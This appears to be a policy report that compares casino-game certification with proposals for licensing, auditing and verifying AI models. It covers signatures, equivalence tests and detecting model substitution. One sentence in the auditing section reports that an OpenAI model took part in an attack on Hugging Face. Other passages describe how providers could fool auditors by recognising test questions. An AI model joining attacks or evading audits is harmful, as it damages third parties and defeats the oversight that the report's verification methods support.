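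The machines spread to bars, petrol stations, laundromats and pizza parlours. The American Gaming Association, which represents the licensed casino industry, estimated that Pennsylvania had nearly 70,000 of them, more than any other state, according to the law firm article *Better To Be Lucky Than Good?*. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Responds to Pennsylvania Supreme Court Ruling ‘Skill Games’ Illegal* says they far outnumber the regulated slot machines in the state's casinos. The state's Independent Fiscal Office estimated that taxing skill games could eventually raise more than $1 billion a year, Caruso, Meyer and White (2026) reported in *Skill games are slot machines, must adhere to Pa.’s gambling law*.

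In June 2026 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court overturned both decisions, by four votes to two according to *PA Supreme Court* (2026). Wecht wrote that the lower court's reasoning would let anyone move a casino's slot machines into a backyard and escape the gaming law by not applying for a licence, which "subverts the entire purpose of a license". The court gave the legislature 120 days to act before the police could act. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Pace-O-Matic supported proposals to charge a $500 fee per machine without confining the machines to casinos and other licensed slot machine premises.

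The legislature missed the deadline, and skill game machines began to disappear from businesses (The Express, *The legislature didn’t act on skill games*, 2026). Later in October, Democratic leaders in the state House said a deal to legalise and tax the machines was dead (The Express, *House Dems say GOP discord dashed deal on a skill games bill*, 2026).

A definition broad enough to cover skill games can also cover things that nobody meant to ban. Pace-O-Matic argued that arcade games that give out prize tickets would become illegal too. Wecht replied that the company's machine "is not a game for children to win prizes" (Altoona Mirror, 2026). Earlier cases had also spared games whose prizes were worth less than the price of playing. But the court accepted that some arcade machines might in theory meet the definition, according to News From The States.

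No AI licensing proposal appears to discuss skill games, but companies would have the same incentive to avoid a chatbot law. If the law covered models above a certain scale, as Altman suggested, a developer could release one just below the threshold. If it covered mental health advice, a company could call its product a companion. Judges would have to decide which label was honest, and that can take years. Pace-O-Matic's case began in 2018 and took eight years to reach a final ruling on the law, during which AI companies released many generations of models.

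An offshore gambling site can offer untested games to people in Pennsylvania or Britain, but regulators there cannot enter its offices. They have to act through whatever they can reach, such as the banks that handle the payments. Carpenter and Ezell expect AI developers to have a similar choice of where to operate, since laboratories and data centres may move to countries whose rules cost less to follow. They conclude that countries would need to agree on at least minimum standards.

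### Models that anyone can download

Once thousands of people have copied an open-weight model, police cannot take it back the way they can take a skill machine out of a bar. In 2024, Wheeler described open models as smaller and less powerful than those of the big companies but good enough for many purposes, and he expected them to keep improving.

Approval could usefully take only about as long as open models lag behind closed ones. Suppose a closed model has to wait five months for its certificate while open models stay three months behind. During the last two months of the wait, anyone could download an uncertified model about as capable as the one awaiting approval. If the delay was meant to keep a dangerous ability from the public, it would no longer achieve much. If open models were seven months behind, the certificate would be issued before they caught up. Strict certification might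 also widen the gap, because developers of open models can learn from a closed model's answers only after that model is available.

A government has some ways to respond. Carpenter and Ezell argue that training a leading model takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice and report it, so a domestic developer would struggle to prepare a release in secret. Once the weights are public, a law could still apply to the companies that host the model for others, much as Pennsylvania's law applies to the bars as well as the manufacturer. That would protect most customers who want a reliable product and don't want to run their own servers.

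Licensing deployed models would do little to stop a criminal with suitable hardware and a downloaded copy. Licensing developers would not solve this either, because a company abroad does not need an American licence to train a model there and publish its weights.

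## The case for licensing the developer's process

If every version of a chatbot needed its own certificate, a company that edited its system prompt every week would need a new certificate every week. Advocates of process licensing would have the regulator examine how the company tests its models, who can stop a release, and what happens after an incident, all of which change more slowly. A company that passed could release new versions under its own procedures, and outside auditors would regularly check whether it was following them.

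A licence for developers could also cover dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model's weights or the company's own use of a faulty model. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the case for assessing the organisations that build models instead of each model.

Someone still has to judge the developer's procedures, and few officials know enough about AI to do it. One solution, proposed before ChatGPT was released, is for governments to license private regulators and require developers to hire them.

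### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the first version of this proposal in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets it out in detail. The scheme would regulate Clark's company, among others.

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and agencies cannot write detailed technical requirements for AI fast enough, so current rules leave the detail to industry standards bodies. Most experts on those bodies' committees work for the companies that will adopt the standards. This did little harm with riverboat boilers in the nineteenth century, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But how much risk or unfairness to accept from an AI system is a political choice, and voters cannot hold a standards committee to account for it.

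In a regulatory market, the government first decides what results it wants. It can set a numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of false statements by chatbots, or a principle. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests requiring that a model not raise the risk of a non-state group developing a biological weapon above the risk from tools without AI.

The government then licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. To get a licence, each must show that its methods achieve the required results. Every developer must by law hire one of them, but can choose which and can switch later. The private regulator turns the government's goal into detailed requirements, checks whether its customers meet them, and can fine those that don't. A developer in good standing with its private regulator is also in good standing with the government.

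The government keeps measuring the results and can restrict, suspend or revoke a private regulator's licence. Suppose it allows at most five dangerous answers in every 10,000 conversations about medicines. It samples conversations from many chatbots and finds an average of three per 10,000 among one private regulator's customers and nine among another's. It can revoke the second regulator's licence without knowing which of that regulator's tests went wrong, and its customers must then find another regulator.

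This threat is credible only if there are several private regulators. If one firm checked every developer, the government could hardly close it without halting the industry. Hadfield compares the scheme to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under a federal agency's supervision. Unlike that body, which has no competitors, Hadfield's private regulators would compete, to encourage them to invest in better and cheaper ways to check AI. Developers would pay the firms that check them, which is a conflict of interest, but Hadfield points out that a firm without a licence has no customers.

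No published proposal appears to compare regulatory markets with gaming laboratories. A laboratory in Nevada tests devices against a standard the state wrote, including the minimum RTP of 75 percent. A private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's scheme would both write and apply the detailed standard, so the government would delegate much more. The private regulator would also decide what to examine. It might approve a developer's release procedure or insist on testing every version, so a regulatory market could still end up certifying versions.

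Hadfield and Clark use red teaming for biological weapons as an example. The government would announce when it expected to license red-teaming companies and when developers would have to hire one. A group of experts would then judge applicants against a general principle, that a company's work "warrants high confidence" that hostile users could not get significant help from the model. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence and could add more specific measures as they learned.

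In this example, the experts are judging methods, because the government has few results to judge. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year under a careful private regulator and 2 percent under a careless one. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then about 95 percent under the careful regulator and about 90 percent under the careless one, so the government could learn almost nothing from a clean record about which was which. Judging private regulators by results is therefore much more promising for bad medical advice than for the catastrophes that Sanders fears.

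### California, Illinois and the bills elsewhere

Several American legislatures have taken up parts of this idea. Under an early version of California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, private bodies designated by the state's Attorney General would have certified AI models and applications, and a developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some civil lawsuits, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A later draft would have set up a commission to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

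Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker law on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also write procedures for suspending a designation, for instance after a conflict of interest or a cybersecurity lapse. But no developer has to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

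A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for independent verification, reported that Newsom released a plan in November 2026 for putting the state's new AI laws into effect.

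Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits of leading AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit rule covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

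The version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois Senate passed requires the developer's framework to cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also review its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note taking.

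California will therefore designate verifiers that nobody has to hire, while Illinois will require developers to hire auditors but will not license them. Hadfield and Clark's scheme needs licensing, an obligation to hire, and a government target for results, which neither state has set. The Illinois law is closer to what Hadfield calls management-based regulation, in which a company writes its own risk management plan and has to show that it follows the plan.

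Other efforts are at an earlier stage. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing for AI verifiers, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but later negotiations removed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would license independent bodies to verify developers' work. The Illinois law requires no audits before 2028, so these laws have produced no evidence yet about whether audits make models safer.

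### What an auditor would look at

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), proposes a thorough audit in which outsiders would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluate both their systems and their practices. The auditors would need deep but secure access to information that the companies do not publish.

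The paper describes four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and covers one AI system. The auditors query several versions of the model under different settings and see a limited amount of confidential information about the system and the decisions behind it. An audit at the second level takes months and also covers the company's broader practices. Auditors interview staff in several departments and see samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and information about earlier incidents. They can also test the model with its safeguards removed.

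Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become the industry's auditor, so somebody else would have to build the auditing firms. Those firms would also need better tests, because building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want remains "notoriously difficult," according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

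Developers already do some of this work voluntarily. They began with red teams of their own staff and later brought in outsiders, such as the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research. In 2023 Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to study whether its models could speed up the development of biological weapons. Google DeepMind has described an evaluation in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Pasfield's certificate would also rely on hidden questions.

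A voluntary check usually depends on the developer's cooperation. An OpenAI model took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR's investigation of the attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. An investigator that relies on such help would struggle to examine a company that refused to give it. A legal right of access would remove that weakness. Hadfield and Clark add that the government, not the developer, should decide what the tests must achieve.

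### Gaming regulators check the company and the product

Gaming regulators have always been able to check both companies and products. Nevada, for example, requires a licensed manufacturer and an approved device. Some regulators let suppliers release certain updates under a change management program, an approved procedure for sorting updates by risk. These programs supplement product approval, so gambling offers no example of a process licence that replaced certification.

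Process licensing may still work for chatbots. Nevada can practically approve every new gaming device because a slot machine's odds can be calculated and the machine may stay in use for years. It also has good reason to examine the machine, because a gaming licence mainly concerns the fitness of a company and its people, and an honest manufacturer with poor testing can hold one. A process licence for AI developers would cover the testing directly, which might leave fewer problems for a product check to find.

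Still, the gaming arrangement suggests a compromise. A legislature could license developers, require a certificate for the first version of a mental health coach or another sensitive product, and let licensed developers make later changes under their own procedures. Vietnam's AI law is closer to certification. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), it requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes.

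### Good paperwork and bad products

The main objection to process licensing is that a company can keep excellent records and still release a dangerous model. A slot machine that returns only 70 percent of the money wagered fails certification in Nevada, however carefully its manufacturer documented the design. A process audit may have no comparable minimum standard for the model itself.

Hadfield and Clark's own example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It requires a business to adopt a policy, set objectives such as fairness, assess its impacts, and document what it does, but leaves all the technical detail to the business. Two companies could therefore comply equally well while one tolerated ten times as many harmful answers as the other.

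The Illinois law has a similar weakness. Each developer defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as a possible catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. A developer that set its thresholds too high could release a dangerous model and still receive a clean report.

Supporters of process licensing reply that a proper audit examines more than documents. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may expose gaps between their written policies and what they do. An auditor who can interview engineers, read test logs and run the model without its safeguards has a fair chance of catching a company that doesn't follow its written safety procedure. That is a good answer where a company breaks its own rules, but the audit does nothing if the company follows rules that are too weak.

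Hadfield and Clark would guard against weak rules by judging private regulators on results. If a regulator approves a sloppy procedure, its customers' chatbots will give too many bad answers, and the government can withdraw the regulator's licence. This works when harms are frequent and someone counts them. For rare catastrophes, a legislature could at least set the danger thresholds instead of leaving them to developers. But it would then need technical knowledge, and Hadfield and Clark proposed private regulators because government lacks that knowledge.

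## How inspectors know which version is running

A certificate describes the software that a laboratory tested, so an inspector has to establish whether a machine on the casino floor still runs it. Gaming regulators do this by comparing software signatures, because watching the screen isn't enough, as Lobstermania showed. A chatbot regulator would need an equivalent check for a system in a distant data centre.

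### A signature in miniature

A software signature, also called a hash, comes from applying a fixed rule to a file. In the invented game from the first section, 2 numbers out of 1,000 won the jackpot, 175 won a small prize and 823 won nothing. Suppose the game's file contains only those three figures, and the rule is to multiply each by its position in the list, add the results and keep the last two digits. The sum is (1 × 2) + (2 × 175) + (3 × 823) = 2,821, so the signature is 21. If someone changes the 175 to 137 and the 823 to 861, the sum becomes 2,859 and the signature becomes 59. An inspector who knows only the certified signature can tell that the file has changed without reading the file.

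This rule is far too weak for a casino. A cheat could cut the small-win range to 75, which lowers the RTP from 90 to 50 percent, and the sum would be 2,921, so the signature would still be 21. Matches are easy to find because there are only 100 possible signatures. Nevada uses SHA-1, which turns a file of any length into 160 bits, usually written as 40 characters. That allows about 10⁴⁸ signatures, so two files will practically never match by accident.

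Two different files can be deliberately made to have the same signature. In 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 signature. They had to construct the two files together. Nobody has publicly shown how to make a second file that matches an existing one, which a thief would need to do to alter an approved game without changing its signature. A dishonest manufacturer is the greater worry, because it could prepare an honest and a crooked version as a pair and submit only the honest one.

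Nevada requires a second calculation, HMAC SHA-1, which mixes a key into the file before hashing it. Files built to match under plain SHA-1 will almost certainly produce different HMAC results. If the inspector chooses a new key at each visit, a machine cannot pass by repeating a stored result. The inspector then needs a copy of the approved file, or a tool that holds one, to calculate the expected result.

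### From the laboratory to the casino floor

Identifying the running version starts with the laboratory's attestation linking the source code it reviewed to the software it tested. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's Regulation 14, the SHA-1 signatures in the laboratory's report must normally be those of the files as they would appear after installation. Installing a program can unpack or rearrange its files, and the inspector sees only the installed copy.

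The Nevada Gaming Control Board's technical standards require a gaming machine to check that its programs, data and graphics are authentic copies of the approved ones whenever the power comes on, the game resets or someone opens the door. If the check fails, the machine must become unplayable until the operator intervenes. The machine must also search any alterable storage for programs that do not belong there.

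Of the casino games covered by Nevada's rules, those that run partly on a server are the most like a chatbot. The server must check its control programs at least once every 24 hours and whenever someone asks, and must keep the results for 90 days. It must be in a secure area, and nobody can get full administrator access without a second person. Whenever someone adds, removes or alters a control program, the log must show who did it, when and why. Without that log, a dishonest employee could install a rigged program just after the daily check and put the approved one back before the next.

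Ontario's rules are similar, but AGCO, the province's regulator, also requires manufacturers to protect the software while it is running. A casino's monitoring system must be able to retrieve any machine's signatures remotely. Under AGCO's *Part E*, which covers games that rely on a central system, each result must go into a report that nobody can alter and that the regulator can read.

### Reading a machine with GAT

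Inspectors can check which version a gaming machine is running without relying on what the machine reports. Traditionally, they switched it off, opened it, removed the storage medium and read it on a separate device. This kept the machine out of service for a long time and risked damaging the medium, as Thorsten Toms of the laboratory GLI explains in *Empowering Regulators with GAT* (2023).

The Game Authentication Terminal (GAT) is a protocol, or common set of commands, that lets an inspector check a machine's software through a cable. The inspector connects a laptop and tells the machine to calculate its own signatures. The calculation takes a while, so the inspector can start it on a whole row of machines and come back for the results. If a signature matches the one the laboratory issued, the machine holds the certified software. The National Indian Gaming Commission, which oversees tribal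 casinos in the United States, tells inspectors in its *IT-112 System Verification and Authentication Participant Guide* (2018) to compare the signature with the laboratory's certification letter. The guide adds that one submission may produce two or three versions of the same software, so the inspector needs the letter for the right one.

Manufacturers and regulators first had to agree on the protocol. In 2010 several versions of GAT were in use and the industry had no accepted standard for checking software at the machine, according to the Gaming Standards Association (2010). The association, a trade body, set up a committee to write one. Nevada now requires support for GAT 3.5 or higher. Machines must also identify each program by the name under which the regulator approved it, so the inspector knows which certificate entry to look up.

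A hacked machine could report a false signature. Toms replies that the program that calculates the signature is part of the software verified before installation, and that inspectors can still remove the storage medium and test it elsewhere. The first point is weak, because a hacker may have replaced that program since. A fresh HMAC key does not solve the problem either, since the machine could keep a copy of the approved file and hash that while running another. GAT is trustworthy because inspectors can open the cabinet, and Toms describes the protocol as a complement to the older method.

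### What a laboratory could sign for a chatbot

A model's weights are stored in files, so they have a signature like any other file. Half a trillion weights at two bytes each take up one terabyte, which a server would hash in a little over eight minutes at two gigabytes a second. But the weights are only part of the deployed configuration. No published proposal appears to apply Nevada's signature rules to the rest, so the following table is original to this report.

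| Component | What a laboratory could sign | What the signature would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The files | Whether a copy with fewer digits, which has a different signature, behaves the same |
| System prompt and sampling settings | The text and the values | Parts that the software fills in for each user, such as the date |
| Filters | The filter's own weights and rules | Filters that another company runs |
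| Tools | The code that calls them | What a website returns that day |
| Memory | The code that retrieves it | What each user has stored |
| Serving software | The program and its configuration | Errors already in the certified copy, and the effects of hardware and load |
| Routing between models | The routing rules | Which model answered a particular question |

Anthropic had trouble with the last two rows in 2025. In August and early September, users complained that its chatbot, Claude, was giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults the company found in the way it ran its models. A routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Wrongly configured servers corrupted the output of three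 models for four to nine days. A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, disrupted the step that selects the most probable tokens, affecting Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the longest-running problem with Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. The faults were in the infrastructure, so a daily check of the weights would have passed every day. Checking a signature for the configuration files might have exposed the misconfigured servers. The compiler bug would have been harder to catch, because a signature only shows that two copies are the same. If the laboratory had certified a copy that already contained the bug, every faulty server would have matched the certificate.

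In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, got worse even though the servers running the models worked normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes to the product around the models. On 4 March, the company lowered the default setting for how long a model reasons before it answers. From 26 March, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3 percent drop, and the company removed the line four days after adding it.

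A signature covering the whole of Claude Code would have changed on all three dates, so an inspector could have noticed each change immediately. But correcting a spelling mistake would also have changed the signature. Whichever changes should need approval, a regulator that signs everything must expect many mismatches caused by trivial edits.

### The same question, a different answer

An inspector who can't see the files might ask the chatbot a standard question and compare its answer with the one the laboratory got. Comparing single answers doesn't work at ordinary temperatures, because the software chooses each token partly at random. Answers usually vary even at temperature 0, although the software then always picks the most probable token and should give the same answer every time.

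*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, measured the variation in September 2025. Horace He asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

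The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model performs an enormous number of these additions for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice.

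The order varies because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. That size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which an individual user cannot see or control.

He rewrote the relevant routines to add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. This made the service slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two versions of the fix. Answers may still differ between types of chip or versions of the software, and Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip.

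If a regulator required providers to switch on the slower software only for inspections, the inspector would be testing a mode that the public never uses. Exact comparison is therefore practical only if a provider runs the slower software all the time. Otherwise the inspector has to compare many answers and decide whether their overall pattern fits the certified model.

### Detecting a substitute from outside

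Researchers have developed such tests mainly for customers who suspect that a company is selling them a cheaper model than it advertises. Much of this work starts from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). Its test collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and measures the similarity of any two answers by counting the positions where their tokens match.

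Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 6 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the copy and an answer from the service also agree at 6 positions on average, the distance between the two sources is 6 + 6 − (2 × 6) = 0. If they agree at only 4, the distance is 6 + 6 − (2 × 4) = 4. To check whether a distance of 4 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce a distance at least that large, the tester concludes that the service is running something different from the trusted copy.

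The test had a median power of 77.4 percent in simulations with 25 prompts, answers of up to 50 tokens and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source. Power is the chance that the test flags a model that has changed. Most of the changed models had been stored with fewer digits or had a hidden watermark added to their text. The test was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected every swap of one model for another except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters.

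Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (a provider's access point for one model) through which nine companies offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The test had a 5 percent false alarm rate, so one or two flags would be expected even if every endpoint matched Meta's weights. Some of the flagged endpoints were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. The cause could be an incorrect setting rather than cheating, but an inspector would want to know about either.

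A provider that wants to cheat has better options than replacing the model outright. It could recognise an auditor's questions and treat them differently, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests. It could also use a cheaper model for only some requests, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this kind of mixing. It scores each answer by how improbable its tokens are under the claimed model. A token's surprisal is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the claimed model gives it, so a token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7 and one with a probability of 0.001 has 6.9. The test adds up how far an answer's surprisal exceeds the amount expected from the claimed model and divides the total by its standard deviation. A score above 3 is rare if the claimed model wrote the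 answer.

Honest providers choose different temperatures and other settings, which shift the scores of all their answers together. The test therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores are centred on zero, then counts the answers that score above 3. It flags the endpoint if the count is higher than the claimed model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. One model's developer uses settings on its own service that discourage repeated words, and the test would have flagged that service if the list had not included such settings. If a certificate fixed the settings, the auditor would not have to do much of this guesswork.

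With 200 requests per audit, API-TAIL had a false alarm rate of no more than 6.9 percent on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute wrote 10 percent of the answers, or about 20 of the 200, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected the main substitutes at that rate under the same calibration rules. However, API-TAIL completely missed one substitute that wrote 10 percent of the answers, even with 400 requests. That substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and answering at ordinary length. This case would be especially relevant to a regulator that certifies versions, because a provider that is slow to retire an old version would be running such a model.

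The false alarms also limit what a regulator could do with a result. An honest provider audited weekly, with a 6.9 percent false alarm rate, would fail three or four audits a year. So a failed audit is a good reason to inspect the provider's records, but not to fine it.

### Closed models and cooperative providers

API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, and Gao and colleagues' test needs a trusted sample of answers. Outsiders have neither for a new closed model. They could compare today's answers with the service's answers from last month, but this can only show that something has changed, not whether last month's version was the certified one.

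Other researchers try to identify a model without access to its weights. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test for models that use tools. It puts the model in standard situations, records how often it picks each tool, and compares those frequencies with a reference. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display, because an outsider typically sees only the ordinary user interface and cannot control the sampling. Both approaches need a reliable example of how the genuine model behaves, which the developer or a laboratory would have to supply.

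The task is much easier if the provider cooperates. Sampling uses a stream of random numbers that anyone can reproduce from the seed, the number that starts it. In *DiFR* (2025), the verifier uses the same seed to run the same prompt through a trusted copy of the model, and checks whether the copy would have chosen the same tokens. Rounding still causes occasional differences, but far fewer than a different model would. Given a 300-token sample from the original model and another from a version stored with only 4 bits per weight, the test would rank the altered version's sample as more suspicious more than 99.9 percent of the time. The verifier needs the weights as well as the seed, so the developer of a closed model would have to give somebody access.

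All these tests look for a difference, and failing to find one is weak evidence that the models are the same. An auditor who sends too few requests will find nothing wrong with almost any service. An equivalence test instead assumes that the two models differ by more than a set margin, and a provider passes only if the data rule that out. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests using the same measure of distance as Gao and colleagues. They would suit a licence better because a small sample would count against the provider, but the regulator would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

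### Borrowing Nevada's server rules

Nevada's treatment of server-based games would transfer to chatbots with few changes. A laboratory could sign the weights, system prompt, settings, filters and serving software that it tested, and the provider's servers could check their files against those signatures every day. The rules on logs and two-person access do not depend on what the software does, and they would give an inspector a record of what the provider had installed and when. An auditor of the developer's procedures would want the same record.

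The inspector's power to open the cabinet is much harder to reproduce for language models. A provider may run its model on thousands of computers in several countries, and it could show an inspector one server with the approved files while others ran a cheaper version. Even an honest provider may not know that a tenth of its requests are going to the wrong place, as Anthropic's routing error showed. The inspector therefore needs evidence connecting the signed files to the answers people received.

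Inspectors could check which version customers received by replaying real conversations. A Nevada slot machine must be able to display a complete history of at least its last ten games, including every bet and outcome. A provider could similarly record the full input, seed and version for each conversation, and a laboratory could rerun a random selection on the certified weights using the method in *DiFR*. If 1 percent of conversations had gone to a different model, a random selection of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. The provider could not evade the check by recognising the auditor's questions, because the questions would come from its own customers.

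No gaming or AI regulator appears to require such a replay, and it would involve practical difficulties. The records would contain private conversations, so the laboratory would probably have to work on the provider's premises. That would also avoid sending the weights of an unreleased or closed model to another company that might lose them. Answers that drew on a website or a user's stored memory could be replayed only if the provider had saved the content the model received at the time. The provider would also keep the log itself, so the regulator would need to check that it was complete, for example by having its own staff use the service anonymously and later look for their conversations in it.

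## Whether random behaviour can be tested against a standard

Knowing which version is running helps an inspector only if a laboratory has already established how that version behaves. Slot machines, like language models, behave randomly, but laboratories routinely certify them because the designer writes down the probability of every result beforehand. The laboratory then checks the machine against those figures.

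Some probabilities come from an existing game rather than from the machine's designer. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's Regulation 14, a card in a machine that imitates a live card game must appear as often as it would in the live game, unless players are told of the difference. In a game with one ordinary deck, the ace of spades must have a 1 in 52 chance of being the first card dealt, which anyone can work out without the manufacturer's help.

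### Reading the code and simulating the game

A fault in any step between the random number generator and the prize can change the odds, even if the generator is perfect.

Suppose a generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the game needs a number from 0 to 9. A careless programmer divides by 10 and keeps the remainder. But 256 is not a multiple of 10, so 26 of the generator's numbers give each result from 0 to 5, and only 25 give each result from 6 to 9. Each low result has a probability of 10.2 percent, and each high result 9.8 percent.

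A reviewer can find this fault by reading one line of code. Counting results is much slower. After 10,000 draws, the chi-squared test that Nevada uses would still miss the fault about four times in five. This is one reason regulators want the source code. Ontario's regulator, AGCO, requires the reviewer to account for every place where the program calls the generator. No routine may alter the result or bypass the generator, and the program may not contain hidden code that could affect the game.

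The laboratory also collects results in bulk. For a game that draws five numbers from 1 to 49, an example in the submission requirements of GLI (2016) calls for 51 million five-number records. Some games need hundreds of millions of draws, which can take from hours to months to collect. A sample of that size would almost certainly expose the remainder fault.

To check the RTP, the laboratory first adds up the pay table, as in the first section. According to GLI's *How Casino Games are Tested*, it then usually writes its own simulation from the source code, mathematical documents and rules, and runs billions of games. If the simulated RTP differs from the designer's figure, somebody has made a mistake. The rarest prizes may come up only a few times even in billions of games, so testers also force those results and check that the machine pays correctly. Britain's Gambling Commission adds manual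 play, since an hour of it shows a tester most of the common prizes.

### The chi-squared test

Nevada requires the random selection process to meet 95 percent confidence limits on a chi-squared test, which compares how often each result occurred with how often it should have occurred. For each result, the tester takes the difference between the observed count *O* and the expected count *E*, squares it and divides by *E*. The sum is the test statistic:

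χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

In 10,000 plays, the invented game from the first section should produce 20 jackpots, 1,750 small wins and 8,230 losing plays. If a tester counts 28 jackpots, 1,790 small wins and 8,182 losing plays, the statistic is 64/20 + 1,600/1,750 + 2,304/8,230, or about 4.4. For a game with three possible results, the statistic exceeds 5.99 by chance alone only 5 percent of the time, so the game passes. With 32 jackpots, 1,750 small wins and 8,218 losing plays, the statistic would be 7.2 and the game would fail.

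A fair generator therefore fails this test one time in twenty. The Nevada Gaming Control Board allows for this in machines with hardware generators, such as a physical wheel. These machines must repeat the test on their latest 10,000 results and stop play only after two failures in a row. If the two tests use separate results, a fair machine fails both one time in 400.

Other regulators set the limit at 99 percent, including Indiana (Justia's *Indiana Administrative Code*) and the federal government (a rule published by FindLaw). The higher limit makes the test easier to pass. A fair generator fails only one time in 100, but a slightly biased one also passes more often.

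A generator can produce every number at the correct frequency and still be predictable. One that repeatedly counted from 1 to 1,000 would get a perfect chi-squared score, but a player who noticed the pattern could predict every jackpot. The federal rule therefore also lists tests for recurring patterns and for correlation between successive results. For machines approved from 1 January 2027, Nevada will require software generators to be cryptographically secure, meaning that nobody can feasibly predict their next output, and to pass a recognised battery of randomness tests.

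Running more tests produces more false alarms. A fair generator subjected to 20 independent tests at the 95 percent confidence level has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one, so a laboratory must decide in advance how to treat a single failure.

### How far the payback can stray

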